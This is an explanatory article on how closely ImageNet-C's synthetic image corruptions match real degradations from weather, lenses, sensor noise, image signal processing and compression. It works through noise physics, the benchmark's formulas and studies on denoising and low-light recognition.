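# How well synthetic image corruptions match real camera, sensor and compression degradations

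## What are synthetic corruptions, and what happens inside a camera?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a category for it, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". Today's classifiers are neural networks, which learn the categories from large collections of labelled pictures. ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, has long been the standard test. Researchers run a classifier on validation pictures it was not trained on, and the share it labels correctly is its clean accuracy. The photographs classified in everyday use are often worse than the ones in the test. People take them in fog, at dusk or with an unsteady hand, cameras smooth and sharpen them, and websites shrink them and compress them again.

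Such corruptions can drastically lower accuracy. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used network, has an accuracy of 80.1% on clean images, 56.3% with synthetic noise, 47.6% with motion blur and 44.3% with snow. DINOv2, a stronger and more recent network, drops from 84.5% to 67.2% with either motion blur or snow. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that human vision, unlike these classifiers, copes well with snow, blur and coarse pixels, and argued that classifiers in safety-critical systems need the same tolerance.

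The damage in all of those figures came from software. A synthetic corruption is a degradation that software adds to a finished, clean picture. A real degradation is a loss of quality from taking, processing, storing or sending a picture. Synthetic corruptions are convenient because researchers already know the right label and can show a network the same picture with and without the damage. Real foggy photographs cost money to collect, and they differ from clear ones in place, season and subject as well as in fog. But the convenience is of little use if a classifier that withstands synthetic fog still fails in real fog.

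### ImageNet-C and its error measure

ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark of this kind, consists of the ImageNet validation pictures after Hendrycks and Dietterich had run 15 corruption algorithms over them. The algorithms fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise (meant for low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels, as bit errors can cause);
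- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur, the last for a camera that moves quickly toward its subject;
- weather: snow, frost on a lens or window, fog, and brightness, for changes in daylight;
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches and squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 algorithms runs at five severity levels, from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest), giving 75 corrupted versions of every picture. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation, such as a different fog cloud for each picture. They discourage training on the 15 corruptions, since a network trained on them would look more robust than it is. For tuning methods, they supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation).

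The benchmark's score is the mean corruption error. Let $e_f(c,s)$ be the share of pictures that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity level $s$. The corruption error for $c$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}_f(c) = \frac{e_f(c,1)+\dots+e_f(c,5)}{e_{\text{AlexNet}}(c,1)+\dots+e_{\text{AlexNet}}(c,5)}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet is an older network that serves purely as a yardstick. Some corruptions are harder than others (fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does), and dividing by AlexNet's errors puts them on a common scale. For ResNet-50 the values run from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass, with an mCE of 76.7%. On clean pictures the same network makes only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%). Much of its advantage therefore disappears once the pictures are damaged.

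A second measure, the relative corruption error, isolates that loss by subtracting each network's error on clean pictures, $e_f(\text{clean})$, once for every severity level:

$$\text{Relative CE}_f(c) = \frac{e_f(c,1)+\dots+e_f(c,5)-5\,e_f(\text{clean})}{e_{\text{AlexNet}}(c,1)+\dots+e_{\text{AlexNet}}(c,5)-5\,e_{\text{AlexNet}}(\text{clean})}$$

ResNet-50's average here is 105%, meaning that corruption reduces its accuracy slightly more than it reduces AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that mCE fell across successive networks mostly because their general accuracy improved, which matters when validating the benchmark against real photographs.

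Their formal definition of corruption robustness already contains a claim about the real world. It is the expected accuracy

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is a picture from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ its label, and $C$ a set of corruptions whose probabilities approximate how often each occurs in reality. The mCE has no such frequencies in it. It gives frosted glass the same weight as JPEG, although most cameras save JPEG files and few people photograph through frosted glass. It also depends on each algorithm being a fair copy of the thing it is named after. Later benchmarks widened the choice of corruptions, and one of them uses the geometry of the scene to place blur and fog more plausibly. In a survey of the field, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *Larger is not Better*, granted that synthetic sets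 may miss variation that occurs in practice, and defended them as common ground for comparing models.

### One photograph, from scene to file

To judge how well synthetic corruptions match real degradations, we need to know how the real ones arise. Suppose someone with a phone photographs a dog running across a park on a foggy evening.

The first losses happen before the light reaches the phone. Fog scatters some of the light from the dog away from the lens and scatters other light into it. The effect grows with distance, so the trees behind the dog fade more than the dog does. There is also little light because it is evening. No camera setting removes either problem from the scene.

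Next, the lens brings one distance into sharp focus and spreads points at other distances into small discs. The blur kernel is the pattern that a single point spreads into. The lens also delivers less light to the corners than to the middle, which is called vignetting. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) puts a phone's sensor at roughly 5 by 4 mm, compared with 36 by 24 mm in a full-size camera, and estimates that the phone's small aperture gathers about a hundredth as much light.

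The camera can compensate by leaving the shutter open longer, but then the running dog smears across the picture. An optical stabiliser counteracts the shaking of the hand, but not the dog's movement. The camera can also raise the ISO setting, which multiplies the recorded signal and the noise along with it. Too much exposure destroys detail in bright areas, because a pixel can hold only so much charge and can't record any more light once it is full.

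The sensor is a grid of photodiodes that turn photons into charge. Photons arrive at random, so two pixels under identical light can record different counts. This variation is called shot noise. The electronics that read out the charge add read noise, and *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) lists thermal noise in the pixels as another source. Each photodiode sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so it measures only one colour. The filters are usually arranged in a repeating mosaic called the Bayer pattern. The sensor's readings, which are proportional to the light received, form the RAW image. A typical phone sensor distinguishes 1,024 levels per pixel, and a larger camera distinguishes 4,096 to 16,384.

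A dedicated chip, the image signal processor (ISP), turns a RAW image into a viewable one in a few milliseconds, and in doing so changes every earlier degradation. According to Delbracio and colleagues, the ISP first subtracts the small reading that the sensor gives in total darkness, fills in dead pixels from their neighbours and brightens the corners to undo vignetting. It then performs the following steps.

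1. Demosaicing. The ISP estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from nearby pixels, which means that two thirds of the colour values in a photograph are interpolated. An error in one reading now leaks into its neighbours.
2. White balance. The ISP estimates the colour of the light and divides each colour channel by it, so that white fur looks white. A wrong estimate tints the whole picture.
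3. Colour and tone. After converting the colours to a standard space, the ISP applies a tone curve that squeezes the sensor's range into the 256 levels of an ordinary picture. In the resulting sRGB image, values no longer rise in proportion to light: under a simple power curve with exponent 1/2.2, doubling the light raises the pixel value by about 37%.
4. Noise reduction. Weak smoothing leaves grain, and strong smoothing wipes out the texture of the fur together with the noise.
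5. Sharpening. The ISP exaggerates fine detail and edges, including whatever noise has survived.

The order of the processing steps is not fixed. Delbracio and colleagues place noise reduction after the tone curve but add that some chips do it earlier, or twice. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) puts it before white balance, while the values are still proportional to light. Manufacturers keep most of the algorithms secret and tune them by eye. They even sell the same camera with more vivid colours in some regions than in others. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) notes that many ISP operations are meant to please viewers, regardless of their effect on machine vision.

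Most phones take several frames and merge them. Google's HDR+ method combines 2 to 8 deliberately underexposed frames. If nothing moved, averaging $N$ frames would cut the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. To handle movement, the software aligns the frames piece by piece and uses a single frame where they don't match. In a photo of a dog running on grass, noise can therefore be low on the grass and high on the dog. Faulty alignment leaves double edges.

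Finally, the phone resizes the picture if the user wants a smaller or zoomed one, then saves it, usually as a JPEG. This format discards fine detail to save space and often stores colour more coarsely than brightness. If the user posts the picture online, the website may shrink it and compress it again.

| Stage | Real degradation that enters there | Nearest ImageNet-C corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Scene and weather | fog, snow, frost on a window, darkness | fog, snow, frost, brightness |
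| Lens | missed focus, vignetting | defocus blur |
| Exposure | smearing from movement, burnt-out highlights | motion blur, zoom blur |
| Sensor | shot noise, read noise, faulty pixels | shot, Gaussian and impulse noise |
| ISP | colour casts, smeared texture, exaggerated edges, ghosting | contrast, loosely |
| File and sharing | compression artefacts, lost resolution | JPEG, pixelation |

Elastic transformation has no obvious place in the table, and frosted glass belongs there only if the camera is shooting through such glass. The ISP row has the fewest entries, although every ordinary photograph passes through that stage.

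### Where the software intervenes

ImageNet-C applies all 15 corruptions after the last stage in the table. In the adapted copy of its code that ships with the software library yamle, many of the corruption functions divide the image's pixel values by 255, apply the corruption, and multiply by 255 again. Those 0-to-255 values are the finished sRGB image, after demosaicing, smoothing, sharpening and compression.

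Noise from a real sensor passes through every later step in the camera, which affects its texture. *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) identifies spatial correlation, meaning that neighbouring pixels have related errors, as a main feature of noise in sRGB images, and gives compression as a frequent cause. The benchmark's Gaussian noise starts out independent from pixel to pixel. It does undergo compression, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs, but it skips demosaicing, the tone curve and noise reduction.

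*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) also notes that the signal leaving the sensor limits what later processing can achieve. A photograph taken in near darkness lacks the faint detail in the shadows. Software that corrupts a well-lit photograph starts with that detail, and a mild corruption may leave enough of it for a classifier to use.

In this literature, a "clean" image is simply one to which researchers have added no corruption. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* notes that real datasets already contain noise, blur and similar flaws, and suggests that training on them gives ordinary networks some of their resistance to corruption.

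Software can also apply corruptions at an earlier stage of image processing. *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution* (2026) describes a simulation used to train programs that enlarge phone pictures. It takes an image with values proportional to light as the scene and scales it to the range of a particular sensor. It then applies a blur kernel, reduces the resolution, imposes the colour mosaic, undoes the white-balance gains and finally adds noise, at a strength that depends on a randomly chosen ISO setting. Each degradation occurs roughly where it would in the camera. This requires calibration, so the researchers had to model nine phone cameras one by one, whereas the ImageNet-C code runs on any picture from any source.

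### Similar pictures, different causes

A photo of a dog can be blurred because the dog ran during the exposure, the lens focused on the trees, or the ISP smoothed away detail in its coat along with the noise. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) use blur as their leading example of how different causes can produce similar degradations. Defocus depends on aperture, depth and focus. Motion blur depends on how things moved while the shutter was open. ISP smoothing depends on an algorithm and is often uniform across the frame. It tends to accompany high ISO settings and dim light, while missed focus can also happen in bright light. A network that tolerates one type of blur may still fail on another, so we can't tell which real photographs a benchmark result applies to if it only specifies "blur".

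Their remedy is to label every degradation twice, once for its main visible effect (noise, blur, compression and eight others) and once for the stage that causes it. There are four causal stages:

- environment, e.g. fog, snow or something blocking the view;
- sensor and optics, e.g. noise, defocus and motion blur;
- processing and codec, e.g. wrong white balance, JPEG artefacts and lost resolution;
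- transfer and system, e.g. memory faults or a bad cable between sensor and processor.

The last of these, transfer and system, covers faults in a device's data path. A website compressing a picture again counts as codec damage. Becker and colleagues place none of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions under transfer and system. They took such faults from a separate study of broken cameras, and in their tests on object detectors, these faults caused abrupt failures that the usual corruptions represent poorly.

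Assigning causes takes some judgement. Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute impulse noise to bit errors, which sounds like a data-path fault, while Becker and colleagues place it with sensor noise. Brightness stands under weather in ImageNet-C, but in the newer scheme it belongs to a group whose primary source is processing. Becker and colleagues accept this and call their assignments a convention for annotators. A more serious limit is that the label records which cause a corruption imitates. ImageNet-C's defocus blur counts as optical although a program computed it long after the lens, the sensor and the ISP had done their work, so the label is no evidence that the imitation is good. (Becker and colleagues also measured how strong the benchmark's severity levels really are, a separate problem.)

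### Three tests of fidelity

"Realistic" can mean at least three things for a synthetic corruption, and they can come apart.

Resemblance is the most literal criterion. A simulation meets it if its images have statistics similar to those of images degraded in reality, such as noise that varies with brightness in the same way or blur kernels of the same shapes. Predicting a classifier's actual accuracy in fog requires resemblance, and the simulated fog must also have the right strength.

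Rank agreement is a weaker requirement. To test it, researchers run many models on both kinds of pictures and check whether the models that score better on the simulation also score better on real degradations. If they do, the benchmark can still help choose between models, even if the simulated pictures look wrong and the absolute scores are far off. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares how networks that label every pixel of a street scene score on ImageNet-C's snow at severity level 3 and on photographs from real snowy drives. The synthetic snow looks unlike real snow to a human observer, yet the two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.867, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a rising straight line. These networks were not classifiers, and the snow's resemblance was judged by eye, without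 measured statistics.

High agreement of this kind can also arise because generally better networks tend to do better on every test, so two tests can rank models alike even if they have nothing else in common. Much of the progress on ImageNet-C came from general gains in accuracy, so a correlation is more convincing when it holds among models with similar clean accuracy.

Training transfer concerns changes to a single model. Augmentation means altering the training pictures so that the network learns to cope with variation. Training transfer holds when an augmentation that raises the score on synthetic corruptions also raises the score on real degradations. An engineer who uses the benchmark to decide how to train relies on this. Rank agreement across existing models does not guarantee it, because a new augmentation can teach a network to cope with some peculiarity of the software that generates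 the corruptions.

In an experiment by Baek and colleagues, a gain on ImageNet-C did not carry over to pictures taken with a real camera. They displayed ImageNet pictures on a screen and photographed them under varied lighting and camera settings, then trained versions of ResNet-50 with different augmentations. Adding two aggressive methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, to a basic set raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but accuracy on the rephotographed pictures fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. A drop of 1.3 points on one network is weak evidence that the augmentations do harm.

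## How does simulated noise differ from real sensor noise and low light?

Noise is the easiest degradation to check for realism, because physics predicts how much noise a sensor should produce and how it should vary with brightness. ImageNet-C's three kinds of noise each have a plausible physical basis, but the benchmark adds them after the camera has processed the image, and that processing changes the pattern physics predicts.

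### The benchmark's three formulas

Let $x$ be one colour value in a clean picture, scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Every pixel has three such values. The benchmark computes each corrupted value $y$ separately and clips anything below 0 or above 1:

- Gaussian noise: $y = x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$;
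- shot noise: $y = k/c$, where $k$ is a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean $cx$;
- impulse noise: with probability $p$, $y$ becomes 0 or 1 (equally often), and otherwise $y = x$.

| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise, $c$ | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise, $p$ | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

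These constants come from yamle's adapted copy of the code, whose list of changes from the original includes none to the noise formulas. At severity level 5, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 97 on a scale of 0 to 255, which turns about one in five mid-grey values completely black or white.

The Poisson distribution describes how many random, independent events occur in a fixed period, such as photons reaching a pixel during an exposure. In the shot-noise formula, $c$ is the average number of photons behind a fully white value, which is three at severity level 5. A white value stays white if it gets three or more photons, which happens 58% of the time. It drops to light grey with two photons (22%), dark grey with one (15%) and black with none (5%). Each colour channel now has only these four shades, compared with 256 in the clean picture.

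Impulse noise also corrupts each colour value separately. At severity level 5, 61% of pixels have at least one of their three colour values wrong, so coloured specks cover the picture. Real sensors have far fewer faulty pixels, and a permanently faulty pixel stays in the same place in every photograph. If the ISP fails to fill one in, demosaicing spreads it into a small coloured blotch.

### How much noise a sensor produces

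Suppose that a pixel collects $S$ electrons on average during an exposure, one for every photon it detects. Divide the exposure into $n$ moments so short that at most one electron arrives in each. The chance of an arrival in any one moment is $S/n$, and the variance of the total count is

$$n\cdot\frac{S}{n}\left(1-\frac{S}{n}\right)=S\left(1-\frac{S}{n}\right),$$

which approaches $S$ as the moments get shorter. The variance of shot noise therefore equals the signal, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{S}$. Better engineering can't remove it. As Li (2021), in *Photon Limited Object Detection Using Non Local Feature Matching and Knowledge Distillation*, points out, the randomness would remain in a perfect sensor with no read noise at all.

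Read noise doesn't depend on the light. The variances of independent errors add up, so a sensor with a read noise of $\sigma_r$ electrons has a total variance of

$$\sigma^2 = S + \sigma_r^2.$$

This is the Poisson-Gaussian model. For a read noise of 3 electrons it gives:

| Signal (electrons) | Total noise | Signal divided by noise | Read noise's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $\sqrt{10{,}009}\approx 100$ | 100 | 0.1% |
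| 100 | $\sqrt{109}\approx 10.4$ | 9.6 | 8% |
| 10 | $\sqrt{19}\approx 4.4$ | 2.3 | 47% |

Bright areas have more noise than dark ones in absolute terms but look cleaner, because the signal grows faster than the noise. Based on the table, a real pixel that collected three electrons, comparable to the benchmark's three photons, would have a total noise of about 3.5 electrons, more than its signal. ImageNet-C's shot noise leaves out the read noise, which would be the larger part of the total at that light level.

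The camera multiplies the electrons by a gain to get RAW values. The variance of these values is still a linear function of their mean, $a\mu + b$, where $\mu$ is the average RAW value, $a$ sets the shot noise and $b$ the read noise. Both $a$ and $b$ rise with the ISO setting. Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022) tested this relationship in *Rawgment* on a sensor developed at Sony. They photographed a colour chart in bursts of 100 frames at three gain settings and computed each pixel's mean and variance over time. A straight line explained more than 98% of the variation in noise strength at every setting. The readings also followed a normal distribution closely, except in very dark pixels, where there were too few distinct values for a smooth curve.

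Real sensor noise differs from camera to camera. In *MERIT*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to make RAW images from one camera look like those from another, and they attribute a significant part of the difference between cameras to noise. They had to measure the noise of each target camera and train their network to reproduce it. ImageNet-C uses the same noise strength for every picture at a given severity level, whatever camera took it.

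### How the tone curve moves noise into the shadows

The ISP's tone curve makes dark areas much brighter and compresses the bright ones. For a simple power curve $y = L^{1/2.2}$, where $L$ is the light as a fraction of white, the slope

$$\frac{dy}{dL}=\frac{1}{2.2}\,L^{\frac{1}{2.2}-1}$$

gives the factor by which a small error in $L$ grows or shrinks. At 1% brightness the factor is 5.6. At 50% brightness it is 0.66.

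For example, in a dim photograph where white corresponds to 1,000 electrons and the read noise is 3 electrons, a patch at 1% brightness collects 10 electrons with a noise of 4.4, and a patch at 50% collects 500 with a noise of 22.6. The bright patch has about five times as much noise in the RAW image. The tone curve reverses the order, giving the dark patch a standard deviation of about 6 levels out of 255 and the bright patch about 4.

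ImageNet-C's shot noise is stronger in bright areas than in dark ones, as in a RAW image, although the benchmark applies it to an sRGB image. Its variance is $x/c$, where $x$ is a tone-mapped value. At severity level 1, the standard deviation is 12 levels in the same dark patch and 28 in the bright patch. The formula is correct for light, but tone-mapped values are no longer proportional to light. As a result, the noise is strongest in the sky and on white fur, where a real photograph has relatively little.

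If we combine the slope with pure shot noise, the standard deviation after the tone curve is proportional to $L^{-0.045}$. That is almost constant: it changes by only 23% between 1% brightness and white. So in how noise depends on brightness, the benchmark's Gaussian noise, with the same $\sigma$ everywhere, is a better imitation of real shot noise than the corruption named after it. (Read noise then adds more to the shadows, and real tone curves are more complicated than a power function.)

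### Why real noise comes in blotches

Neighbouring errors in a photograph are related, unlike the benchmark's, even though they were independent when they left the sensor.

Demosaicing is the first cause of correlated noise. A simple method fills in the missing green value at a red pixel by averaging the four green readings around it. If those readings have independent errors of standard deviation $s$, the average has an error of standard deviation $s/2$, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the error of each neighbour. The filled-in green values, which make up half of the total, are therefore less noisy than the measured ones and partly repeat their errors. More elaborate methods use green detail to guide the red and blue values, so an error in one colour affects the others. The conversion to standard colours mixes the channels again, because each output colour is a weighted sum of all three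 sensor colours.

Noise reduction then averages neighbouring pixels that look alike, which removes fine grain well but leaves errors shared by several neighbours as soft patches. Finally, JPEG's coarser storage of colour spreads colour errors over several pixels. In *GALOSH*, Sato (2026) says the resulting noise looks like film grain in brightness and like blotches in colour. Sato treats the two with separate algorithms because people tolerate grain but find coloured blotches unacceptable.

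Correlation also affects how much noise reaches a classifier. Classifiers usually work on small pictures, so software first shrinks the photograph. Reducing a picture from 4,000 to 250 pixels across averages 256 original pixels into each new one. If their errors are independent, the noise falls by a factor of 16. If the errors come in uniform patches of 4 by 4 pixels, there are only 16 independent errors to average, and the noise falls by a factor of 4. ImageNet-C adds noise to pictures that are already small, so the noise reaches the classifier at full strength and at the finest possible scale, whereas noise from a large photograph is weaker and coarser after shrinking.

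### Denoisers as a test of resemblance

A denoiser, a program that removes noise from pictures, must assume something about what noise looks like. The traditional assumption is white Gaussian noise, which is equally strong everywhere and independent from pixel to pixel. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise is the same apart from clipping and light compression. If real noise resembled white Gaussian noise, denoisers designed or trained for it would work on real photographs.

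Two datasets let researchers test denoising methods on real noise. For the Darmstadt Noise Dataset (DND, 2017), Tobias Plötz and Stefan Roth photographed still scenes at a high ISO setting, then again at a low one with a longer exposure to get a nearly noise-free reference. On these photographs, BM3D, a hand-designed method from 2007 that finds and filters similar patches, beat newer methods that had done well on synthetic noise. The Smartphone Image Denoising Dataset (SIDD, 2018) contains pictures taken with phones. *Learned Nonlocal Feature Matching and Filtering for RAW Image Denoising* (Sánchez-Beeckman and Buades, 2026) reports that the reference pictures for both datasets are hidden and that researchers submit their results for scoring.

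BM3D also assumes white noise, and it does badly on finished phone pictures. Sato compared denoisers on SIDD's sRGB images using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures closeness to the clean reference in decibels (dB). Each extra 6 dB halves the typical error. BM3D and similar methods reached 27 to 29 dB, an error of about 10 levels out of 255. Sato's own method, which needs no training and allows the noise to vary with brightness, reached 35.0 dB. NAFNet, a network trained on SIDD, reached 41.9 dB, an error of about 2 levels.

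The white-noise methods perform poorly for two reasons. They underestimate the strength of the noise because they measure it from differences between nearby pixels, where correlated errors partly cancel. They are also designed for noise with a different pattern. To separate these two effects, Sato gave BM3D the true noise level on 30 very noisy pictures from another dataset. BM3D still scored only 21.3 dB, while Sato's method scored 22.1 dB without being given the noise level.

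Part of NAFNet's lead, however, comes from Sato testing it on the same images it was trained on. The other dataset in the comparison was RawNIND, which Brummer and De Vleeschouwer (2025), in *Learning Joint Denoising, Demosaicing, and Compression*, assembled from 11 camera models. On RawNIND, the trained networks beat Sato's method by only 0.3 to 0.7 dB at high ISO settings, and NAFNet failed numerically on 37 almost black scenes. A network trained on real noise from one set of phones evidently learns the characteristics of those phones and their ISPs as well as those of noise in general.

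Before the ISP, the physics works much better. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RPG-VST*, took two networks trained on white Gaussian noise and used them on RAW images without retraining. They first estimated $a$ and $b$ from flat areas of each picture and then applied

$$T(u)=\frac{2}{a}\sqrt{au+\tfrac{3}{8}a^2+b},$$

a curve that gives the noise nearly the same strength at every brightness. (Its square root acts much like a camera's tone curve.) After denoising, they reversed the curve. On 320 RAW blocks from SIDD, the two networks reached 50.2 and 46.8 dB. With a less careful estimate of $a$ and $b$, they reached only 48.4 and 44.9 dB. The less careful estimate also made 44 and 36 blocks clearly worse than if the networks had worked on the RAW values directly. The better estimate cut those failures to 7 and 4.

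The approach failed in deep shadows. On ELD, a set of 240 very dark RAW pictures from four cameras, one network scored 21.2 dB with either estimate, and 109 pictures came out clearly worse each time than without the curve. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shadows where read noise dominates. The Poisson-Gaussian model therefore describes RAW noise well at moderate light levels but becomes unreliable in near darkness, where a noise simulation would be most useful.

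Brummer and De Vleeschouwer report that denoising before the tone curve and sharpening gives better results than denoising the finished picture. This fits the explanation that each later step in the camera makes the noise harder to describe and to separate from detail.

### Simulating noise at the sensor

Most labelled collections, including ImageNet, contain finished pictures. To add noise where it really arises, researchers have to run the camera's processing backwards, which they call unprocessing. Sánchez-Beeckman and Buades trace the method to work by Brooks and colleagues in 2019, who used it to train denoisers on abundant clean pictures from the web. A typical version works as follows:

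1. Undo the tone curve, so that values are again proportional to light.
2. Undo the colour conversion and the white-balance gains, to recover the sensor's own colours.
3. Keep one colour per pixel, as in the Bayer pattern.
4. Reduce the light if the simulated scene is to be darker, and add noise with variance $a\mu+b$ for some camera and ISO setting.
5. Run an ISP forwards to get a new sRGB image.

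Noise added in step 4 varies correctly with brightness and becomes correlated through demosaicing, so neither effect has to be modeled separately. But steps 1 and 2 rely on guesses about the original camera, and they can't recover the true values of highlights that reached the sensor's limit or detail that the original ISP smoothed away. The new noise is added on top of the smoothed areas. Li (2025), in *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions*, likewise criticizes the use of such RAW images to train detectors because they lack the authentic noise patterns and brightness range of real ones.

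The starting picture is also rarely free of noise. Yoshimura and colleagues therefore calculate how much is missing. If software multiplies a RAW value by $p$ to imitate a shorter exposure, the existing variance shrinks to $p^2(a\mu+b)$, while a real photograph with that exposure would have a variance of $ap\mu+b$. The simulation should add only the difference:

$$p(1-p)\,a\mu+(1-p^2)\,b.$$

For a pixel with 100 electrons and a read noise of 3, halving the light should give a noise of 7.7 electrons. A simulation that ignores the noise already in the original produces 9.3, or 21% too much. At a tenth of the light, the excess is only 3%. Yoshimura and colleagues also found, in their colour-chart photographs, that ignoring the existing noise caused a visible mismatch when they halved the brightness but did no harm when they darkened the pictures strongly.

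For very dark scenes, researchers add sources of noise that the Poisson-Gaussian model leaves out, such as banding and quantisation. Banding occurs because sensors usually read out a row of pixels at a time, and a small error shared by the whole row appears as a faint stripe. Averaging along the row doesn't remove it. Quantisation rounds a continuous voltage to a whole number, which adds a variance of about $q^2/12$ if the steps are $q$ electrons apart. A phone sensor that divides 10,000 electrons into 1,024 levels has steps of nearly 10 electrons, so rounding alone adds about 2.8 electrons of noise, almost as much as the read noise in the table above. At a high ISO setting, the steps represent fewer electrons, so rounding adds less noise.

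Wei, Fu and colleagues (2021) built a detailed noise model of this kind for extreme low light and trained a denoising network on its output. On several sets of real low-light photographs, the network matched, and sometimes beat, one trained on pairs of real noisy and clean photographs. Sánchez-Beeckman and Buades also trained a network on clean RAW images with modelled noise from a variety of sensors, and gave it a map of the expected noise at each pixel. It achieved state-of-the-art results on DND's RAW images and worked on cameras that were not in its training data.

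Simulated noise can therefore pass a demanding test of training transfer in denoising, provided that it is added at the RAW stage and modelled on a calibrated camera. A classifier may not need noise this accurate, because it only has to identify what is in the image rather than estimate every pixel.

### Low light is more than noise

ImageNet-C has no corruption that darkens a whole picture. Its brightness function adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to the brightness of every pixel, so it only lightens the picture. Its contrast function pulls all pixels towards the picture's average colour. Hendrycks and Dietterich link Gaussian noise to low light, but ImageNet-C adds this noise without otherwise changing the picture's exposure or colours. A real photograph taken in low light differs from a bright one in at least four connected ways.

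In real low light, fewer photons reach the sensor. Zhang, Zou and Fu (2026), in *Unified RAW Image Exposure Correction and Restoration*, photographed 223 still scenes at a normal exposure and at shorter ones, down to 1/32 of the light. At 1/32 of the light, white fur that would have given 10,000 electrons gives 312, with a noise of 18 electrons, and is still easy to recognise. A dark patch that would have given 100 electrons gives 3, with a noise of 3.5 electrons, so it almost disappears into the noise.

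The image is then amplified, since it would otherwise look black. Zhang and colleagues write an underexposed RAW image as $Y = rX + N$, where $X$ is the well-exposed image, $r$ is the fraction of light and $N$ is the noise. Dividing by $r$ restores the brightness but turns the noise into $N/r$. With $r = 1/32$, the noise on the white fur becomes nearly six times as strong as in a normal exposure, and no gain setting improves the signal-to-noise ratio that the pixel recorded.

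Colour also becomes less accurate. An ordinary warm bulb emits little blue light, so the ISP multiplies the blue channel by a larger factor, which also amplifies its noise. Small offsets matter more too. If the camera's estimate of the sensor's reading in total darkness is off by one electron in one channel, the error is unnoticeable on the fur but gives the patch with three electrons a strong tint.

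A longer exposure avoids some of this but adds motion blur, and it is easy to simulate the combination of noise and blur incorrectly. In a real exposure, movement smears the light before the sensor records it, so a blurred area has as much noise as a sharp area of the same brightness. Software that blurs an already noisy picture also averages the noise. Spreading each point evenly over five pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, so the blurred picture has too little noise. Yoshimura and colleagues correct for this by adding back the noise that the artificial blur removed.

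Datasets of paired exposures reproduce only some features of real night images. Zhang and colleagues fixed the camera on a tripod, varied only the exposure time within each lighting condition (apart from a higher ISO setting at night), and discarded any scene in which something moved. This allows exact comparisons between a dark picture and its reference, but it excludes motion blur. A daytime scene taken with a short exposure also lacks the street lamps, glare and mixed colours of a real night.

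### Recognition in real darkness

In *Dirty Pixels*, Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to simulate a particular camera's noise on ImageNet images. They measured the noise and lens blur of a Nexus 5 phone, simulated both on the 50,000 validation images and tested Inception-v4, one of the best classifiers at the time. Its accuracy fell from 80.2% on the original images to 75.0% with the noise expected at 24 lux (a unit of illumination), 63.6% at 6 lux and 45.5% at 3 lux. Adding the blur from the edge of the lens reduced accuracy at 3 lux to 19.7%.

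These results connect classification accuracy to a physical quantity, which ImageNet-C's severity levels do not. They are still predictions, because the dark pictures were simulated. Diamond and colleagues also left out the colour mosaic, so they expected the real effect to be worse. They also found a reason not to judge such pictures by eye. A denoiser trained together with the classifier produced images with more noise and artefacts than conventional denoisers did, but the classifier did better with them because they kept more fine detail.

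Most tests on real dark photographs concern detection, where a program must find each object and draw a box around it. Morawski, Chen and colleagues (2021) took more than 7,000 evening street photographs with two cameras for *NOD*, the Night Object Detection dataset, and marked 46,000 people, bicycles and cars in them. A detector trained on other pictures scored 0.728 out of 1 in the less extreme scenes and 0.217 in the darkest ones. After further training on the new photographs, it scored 0.885 and 0.643.

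Some of that improvement must come from learning about these streets, cameras and three types of object. But the gain was much larger in extreme darkness (0.43 against 0.16), which suggests that the detector also learned to cope with low light. The two groups still differed by 0.24. Lost information in the darkest pictures is a likely reason, although those scenes may be harder in other ways too.

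Hong, Wei and colleagues (2021) used both real and simulated pictures in *Crafting Object Detection in Very Low Light*. Their Low-light Object Detection dataset (LOD) pairs long and short exposures from a single Canon camera, in both RAW and sRGB form. People can draw the boxes on the long exposure, where the objects are visible. For training, the researchers supply software that unprocesses ordinary labelled pictures and adds sensor noise. They chose this approach partly because they found that the common alternative, brightening a dark picture before detection, took a lot of computation. LOD covers only eight types of object (Li, 2025).

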